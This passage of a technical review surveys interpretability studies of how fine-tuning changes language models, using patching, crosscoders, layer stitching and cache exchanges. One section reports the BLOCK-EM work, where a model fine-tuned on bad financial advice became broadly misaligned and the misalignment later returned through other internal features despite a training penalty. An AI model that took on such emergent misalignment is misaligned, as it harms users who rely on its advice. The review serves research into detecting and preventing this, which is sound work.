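| Finance | 110% | 100% | 104% |
| Sports | 119% | 98% | 100% |

The heads are largely interchangeable between models. The medical donor does worst, which makes sense because the three heads have only about half as much effect in the medical model as in the other two. As Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge, the transplants copied the heads' outputs, so they show that the heads send similar signals but not that fine-tuning changed their weights in similar ways. The test also didn't measure whether donor heads make a model write misaligned answers.

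### Patching a model in which misalignment returned

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning and used patching to find out why their method eventually failed. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many correspond to something recognizable.

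They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then looked for the features in layer 20 whose average activity differed most between the original and misaligned models. Because a change in activity could be a side effect, they also tested whether adding each candidate's direction to the original model caused misalignment, and whether subtracting it from the misaligned model reduced misalignment. Twenty features passed these tests.

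In new fine-tuning runs, they penalized any change in these features toward misalignment. At one strength of the penalty, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average across six kinds of bad advice, while the models still learned to give the bad advice. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed most, worked much less well or not at all. Because the penalty acts during training, the result is also evidence about how the misalignment forms.

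With longer training, the misalignment returned. The researchers took a checkpoint that was misaligned on about 32 percent of prompts and grafted activations from the original model into it in two ways.

In the first test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced one layer's activations at the prompt tokens and let the model write its answer normally. Replacing early layers' activations reduced misalignment more than replacing late layers' did, which they call weak evidence that the cause lies in the earlier layers. But early grafts would tend to have larger effects wherever the cause lies, because they change the keys and values that all later layers store for the prompt, while late grafts change those of only a few layers.

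In the second test, they replaced the layer-20 activation at every token that the model wrote. Misalignment fell from about 32 percent to zero. No answers were incoherent, and 2 percent were refusals. The layers above 20 kept their fine-tuned weights, so they can't produce the misalignment alone. This result is much clearer than the first test's, but the second test replaced the whole residual stream at those tokens, so it can't show which of the first 20 layers, or which features, are responsible.

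Two other results suggest that misalignment returned through other features in layer 20. It also returned when the researchers froze all layers above 20 during training. A new search of layer 20 found other features that could cause or reduce misalignment, with a little over half the effect of the original ones. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower for longer.

### Finding candidates with crosscoders

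An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one model at a time. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, which makes it a convenient way to choose candidates for patching. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each feature *j* has one activation *f*, which both models share, and a separate direction *d* for each model:

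base activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ × *d*ⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ × *d*ⱼ(chat) + constant

If a feature's base direction has a length of almost zero, only the chat model seems to use it. Earlier work took such features to be new concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. But the original crosscoder also has a training penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

penalty = sum of *f*ⱼ × (length of *d*ⱼ(base) + length of *d*ⱼ(chat))

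The penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways. The first is shrinkage. Suppose that a feature with *f* = 1 contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. If the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the crosscoder chooses each length *d* to minimize

(true length − *d*)² + 0.5*d*

The best choice is the true length minus 0.25, or zero if that would be negative. The chat direction gets a length of 1.75 and the base direction gets zero, so the feature appears new even though the base model has it.

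The second is decoupling. The crosscoder can describe a shared concept with one feature that has a direction of length 1 in each model, or with two features that are each active in only one model. The penalty is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favor the single shared feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one supposedly unique to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

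They labeled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model in this way. But when they checked how well each one could account for the base model's activations, they found that most were present in the base model too. A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely avoids both errors. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalize length. Two features for one concept would take up two of those places, so training favors a single shared feature.

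Patching confirmed the difference. The researchers added the selected features to the base model's activations, ran them through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model reduced this distance by 50 percent near the start of a response, and the other half reduced it by 6 percent. With the original penalty, the features that looked least specific reduced it slightly more than those that looked most specific.

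A much simpler graft did as well as the best half of the features. It used the chat model's activations at the markers between conversation turns and the base model's everywhere else. Loos and Eberle's cache exchanges had also shown that these markers are important, so this graft is a useful baseline for any set of nominated features.

Minder and colleagues point out that even an accurate crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only made an existing one active on different inputs. It therefore can't show whether fine-tuning extended a circuit or enhanced it. To check whether the feature existed before fine-tuning, a researcher could search a wide range of text for inputs on which the base model already uses the same direction.

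## Fine-tuning: testing whether changed late layers need changed early layers

Suppose a researcher finds that fine-tuning changed a model's behavior through its last twelve layers. Those layers may produce the new behavior from the output of the base model's early layers, or they may need the output of the fine-tuned early layers. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher has to run the fine-tuned late layers on activations from the base model's early layers. Tests within the fine-tuned model aren't enough because both the early and late layers have changed there.

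### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its fine-tuned version. Let Y(early, late) be the logit difference of the model built from those two parts. Swapping in the tuned late layers then has two effects, one for each kind of input:

effect on base input = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

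effect on tuned input = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

interaction = effect on tuned input − effect on base input

This is the usual interaction between two parts, here the early and late layers. If it is near zero, the late layers work about equally well on either input. If it is positive, they work better on tuned input. The formula is symmetric, so a positive interaction also means the changed early layers have more effect when the changed late layers follow them.

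To choose the tokens to score, Zhou let both models continue the same prompt with their most likely tokens until their choices differed. The tuned model's choice replaced the correct token and the base model's replaced the wrong one. All four combinations used the tuned model's final normalization and unembedding, so a difference in readout couldn't cause the result.

Zhou applied the test to five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions, cutting each at about 60 percent of its depth. The 600 prompts covered conversation, formatting instructions and safety. On average over the five families, the tuned late layers raised the logit difference by 0.759 on base input and by 2.439 on tuned input:

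interaction = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680

On base input, the late layers therefore kept only 31 percent of their effect. The interaction was positive in every model family, from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral. The swap made the tuned model's token the most likely in 22 percent of cases on base input and 51 percent on tuned input.

These figures apply to the first token where the two models disagree, which isn't a typical token. At random later disagreements, the interaction was 56 percent as large. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models disagreed, it was 3 percent as large. Zhou never let the hybrids write whole answers, so the test shows how the layers work together at one token but doesn't show how a hybrid would behave in use.

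Zhou fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two models' activations on half of the prompts and repeated the test on the other half. The interaction was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a rotation of the whole residual stream can't explain the result. A rotation doesn't correct differences of scale, however. Zhou also varied the cut between early and late layers. The interaction stayed between 1.67 and 1.80 for cuts at 40 to 60 percent of the depth, then fell steadily as the cut moved later, reaching 0.34 when only the last layer was swapped. It was positive in all five families at every cut.

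### Late layers that work on base input

A large change in the late layers doesn't have to depend on changes in the early ones. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On math prompts, its late layers raised the logit difference by 3.430 with input from the base model's early layers and by 3.275 with input from OpenMath2's own early layers. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was −0.154, with an interval that included zero.

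Zhou compared OpenMath2 with six other fine-tuned versions of the same base model on 1,400 mixed prompts:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference optimization | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final | 2.20 |

The spread also makes it unlikely that crossing two checkpoints creates a positive interaction by itself. Zhou trained two more versions, one on ordinary code and one on biomedical text. Both improved on held-out text of the same kind, by 4.7 and 4.8 percent, but their interactions on the mixed prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. The biomedical version's interaction was 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so a test on general prompts can miss a dependence that exists only in the domain the model was trained on.

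The table can't establish that math training changes late layers independently while instruction training changes early and late layers together, because the seven versions differ in their data, training methods and amount of training. Each version also disagrees with the base model at different tokens. The three Tulu rows come from successive stages of one model, but even there the increase could come from a stage's data instead of its training method.

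### The same answers, requested in two ways

Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to give short answers in four formats: plain, JSON, XML, or with the characters reversed. In one condition, Zhou specified the format with an ordinary instruction. In the other, Zhou used invented codes such as "::DAX::", whose meanings the model had to learn. All other settings, including the problems, answers and number of updates, were the same. Each run used 1,928 training examples, and the test used 468 prompts made from 117 new problems.

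All the models learned the task, choosing the right format at least 99.8 percent of the time. Their interactions differed greatly:

| Base model and seed | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
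| Llama 3.1 8B, 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The codes raised the interaction in all six pairs of runs, by 5.56 on average in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a request for JSON in a form that the late layers can use, but have to learn to interpret a new code. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test where in the model the interpretation happens.

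Most interactions in the Llama rows are negative, which happens when either change alone is nearly enough. The codes made the late layers depend more on the early ones than familiar instructions did, but in two of the three Llama runs the tuned late layers still had a larger effect on base input than on tuned input.

Zhou also changed the analysis during the study. At first, the wrong token was the base model's top alternative for each prompt, but the two conditions use different prompts, and their alternatives matched in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to using the same wrong token for both. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Measured with only the correct token's logit, the difference was still 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05.

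### Cutting between tokens instead of layers

Loos and Eberle's cache exchanges divide the work between tokens instead of between layers, with one model processing the prompt and the other writing the answer. Habits mostly moved with the cache and skills mostly didn't, but in further runs this depended on how strongly the model was trained.

They trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German at many learning rates, using small added matrices (LoRA), and then exchanged the cache between the base and tuned models for every prompt token except the last. With the tuned model's cache, the base model answered in German 78 to 97 percent of the time at every rate. With the base model's cache, the tuned model never answered in German at learning rates up to 0.00001, but still did so in 64 percent of answers at 0.0001 and 86 percent at 0.0002. The tuned model therefore needed its own cache after training at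 the lower rates, while at the higher rates either the tuned cache or the tuned weights were usually enough.

The effect was larger when all the weights were trained. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the model answered in German at least 97 percent of the time, but its cache made the base model do so in only 21 percent of answers. The training settings can therefore determine whether the same habit in the same base model lies almost entirely in how it processes the prompt or almost entirely in how it processes the answer. Zhou's controlled runs used a single configuration, so the interactions found in them might also change with the learning rate.

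The skills were less sensitive to these settings. Even at 0.0001, the tuned model's cache didn't let the base model extract records as JSON or parse sentences into a formal notation. In the reverse exchange for parsing, 17 to 41 percent of the tuned models' answers got stuck in repetition when the base model's cache also covered the answer tokens. Some of the accuracy lost there therefore comes from damage from the exchange and doesn't show where the skill is.

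### Judgments that post-training made worse or better

*Represented but misread*, a study from November 2026, used both stitching to find which layers' weights carried a change and patching at selected prompt positions to find where in the prompt the change took effect. The study chose two judgments that post-training had pushed in opposite directions, both with known right answers.

The first question was whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The main test used 119 chapter summaries from textbooks and 119 ChatGPT summaries of the same chapters. The second question was whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true.

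The score, d′, measures how well a model's preference between the two answer words separates the two classes:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. Chance performance gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.62 gives a d′ of 0.43. A negative d′ means the model tends to rank the items in the wrong order. Because d′ doesn't depend on the model's threshold for choosing between answers, a general bias toward answering "human" can't lower it.

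In both OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, supervised fine-tuning made authorship judgments worse and judgments of negated statements much better. Probes already recovered the truth of every negated statement before fine-tuning, though Apertus tended to rank the statements the wrong way around.

The study then stitched base and tuned checkpoints together without a translating layer. Both models have 32 layers, and the numbers in brackets show how many came from the first-named checkpoint:

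| Judgment and model | Base | Tuned | Base layers, then tuned | Tuned layers, then base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |
| Negation, Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 (8), −0.94 (16) | 1.21 (8), 4.15 (12) |
| Negation, OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 3.76 (8), 0.38 (16) | – |

The decline in authorship judgment came from the early layers. OLMo 2 showed the full decline with its first six layers taken from the tuned model and the other 26 from the base model. Applying Zhou's formula to Apertus gives the same result. Swapping in the tuned late layers raises d′ by 0.59 − 0.43 = 0.16 on base input and by −0.04 + 0.50 = 0.46 on tuned input. The tuned late layers improve the judgment in both cases, so the decline must come from the first eight layers.

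On short chat messages, replacing the tuned model's early layers with the base model's again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but producing the effect now took the first 16 tuned layers instead of the first eight.

For negated statements, the improvement came mainly from layers 9 to 16. Replacing the first eight tuned layers with base layers did not reduce it, but replacing the first 16 removed it completely.

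### Where in the prompt the change takes effect

Each patch copied the residual stream from one checkpoint into the other at one layer and one group of positions. On authorship, from layer 14 onward in both models, copying the activations at the text made no difference, while copying those at the question and answer cue after it transferred much or all of the change. At layer 16, for example, the base model's activations at the question and cue raised the tuned Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41.

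The models differed in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, the text's activations didn't transfer the change at any layer. In Apertus, they transferred part of it up to layer 12, and the reverse graft at layers 4 to 12 closed 30 to 64 percent of the gap. The instruction before the text also carried part of the change in the lower layers of both models.

On negated statements, the roles were reversed, and the text mattered more in OLMo 2. The table shows how much of the gap closed when the base OLMo 2 received the tuned model's activations, measured on 100 pairs of statements:

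| Layer | At the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The base model's last 20 layers could use the tuned model's layer-12 representation of the statement almost as well as the tuned model's own last 20 layers could. By layer 16, the relevant information had moved to the token positions after the statement. In Apertus, activations at the statement's positions never closed more than 23 percent of the gap, while activations at the positions after it closed 96 percent by layer 10.

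The prompt in this test puts the question first, so OLMo 2 might have learned to process a statement differently only after being asked to judge it. The study therefore repeated the test with the statement first, and transplanting the statement's activations at layer 12 still closed 75 percent of the gap. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even when the question comes afterward. The study can't explain why Apertus changed elsewhere.

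Two Gemma 3 models fell between these cases, though their base versions gave the two answer words a total probability of only 19 and 26 percent. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onward. By then, those positions had already gathered information from the statement, so the change may have arisen elsewhere.

### Hybrids outside the range of both parents

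Some hybrids scored higher or lower than both of the checkpoints they came from. The two Apertus checkpoints scored 0.43 and −0.04 on authorship, but a hybrid with only the first eight layers tuned scored −0.50, and one with only the first layer tuned scored 0.73. The study tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range between their two checkpoints.

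One possible reason is that fine-tuning changed the early and late layers in ways that partly offset each other. The tuned late layers of Apertus raise the score by 0.46 on tuned input, so a hybrid without them shows the full harm of the early change. That fits the score of −0.50, but it doesn't explain why changing the first layer alone helps.

The other possibility is that these judgments are fragile, because a small disturbance can reorder many texts when a model barely separates two classes. As a control, the study tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on statements about various facts, where fine-tuning had hardly changed the models' judgments. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range, so stitching doesn't disturb judgments in general. But both models were good at judging these facts, so the control can't rule out fragility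 near chance. Ruling that out would require a near-chance judgment that fine-tuning hardly changed, which the study didn't test.

### Changing the direction with a few labels

The fine-tuning data may explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. A search of OLMo 2's data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, the study fine-tuned the base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles, labeled either correctly or at random.

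| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The correct labels made judgments of chat messages worse because the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chats in this collection. Probes trained on the base model's activations at the text still worked after this training, so the labels mainly changed how the model uses what it represents. The result is direct evidence that a small part of the data can set the direction of such a change, but it doesn't explain the original decline, which training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce.

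### Addition in Olmo 3: a null result

A transplant between checkpoints can show whether two models use a piece of information in the same way only if the transplant controls that information. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tried to test this for the carries in addition. In 47 + 38, for example, 7 and 8 add up to 15, so 1 carries over to the tens. The study compared Olmo 3 7B Instruct after supervised fine-tuning with the final model, which had also had preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

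Probes detected carries about equally well in both models. At the end of the prompt, they identified whether a digit receives a carry with 71 percent accuracy in the earlier model and 74 percent in the final one, compared with 57 percent for always giving the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, accuracy was only 57 and 61 percent, respectively. The probes weren't run on the intermediate model, which came after preference optimization.

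The study then tried to reverse a carry in three ways, using problems in which this should change exactly one digit of the answer:

| Intervention | Test set | Earlier model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift activations along the probe's direction | 73 problems | No effect beyond random directions | No effect beyond random directions |
| Swap a learned part of the activation between problems | 64 pairs | 1.6% predicted answers | 12.5% predicted answers |
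| Patch eight tokens at layer 27 | 64 pairs | 0% predicted answers | 0% predicted answers |

The learned part took up about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, so it wasn't too small to hold a carry.

For the crossing, the study used 15 pairs of problems with reasoning that the models had written themselves. It patched activations from the problem with the opposite carry and subtracted the effect of a same-input graft. The values show how far this moved the model toward the predicted digit, in log-probability:

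| Activations from | Into the earlier model | Into the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Final model | 0.21 | 0.27 |

If post-training had changed how the carry is encoded, each model should respond best to its own activations, and the interaction would be positive. The interaction is 0.27 − 0.21 − 0.38 + 0.29 = −0.03, and the study's interval runs from −0.084 to 0.030. A large change in the encoding is therefore unlikely if these effects reflect carries, which is doubtful because the same patch had no average effect on the 64 controlled pairs.

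Several explanations remain possible. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the patches covered, or the models may encode it nonlinearly. The intervention may have been in the wrong place, or the learned swap may have been trained poorly. Or the models may not use a separate carry at all, even though a probe can recover one.

Transplanting written text avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, and it gave a clearer result. On 100 problems, each model received the complete reasoning written by one of the two. Switching from the earlier model's reasoning to the final model's raised accuracy from 89 to 96 percent in the earlier model and from 91 to 95 percent in the final model. Both models had scored at least 98 percent with no reasoning supplied, so the final model's text helped mainly by containing fewer mistakes. Later training improved what the model wrote, but the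 study found no reliable sign that it changed how the model used the text.
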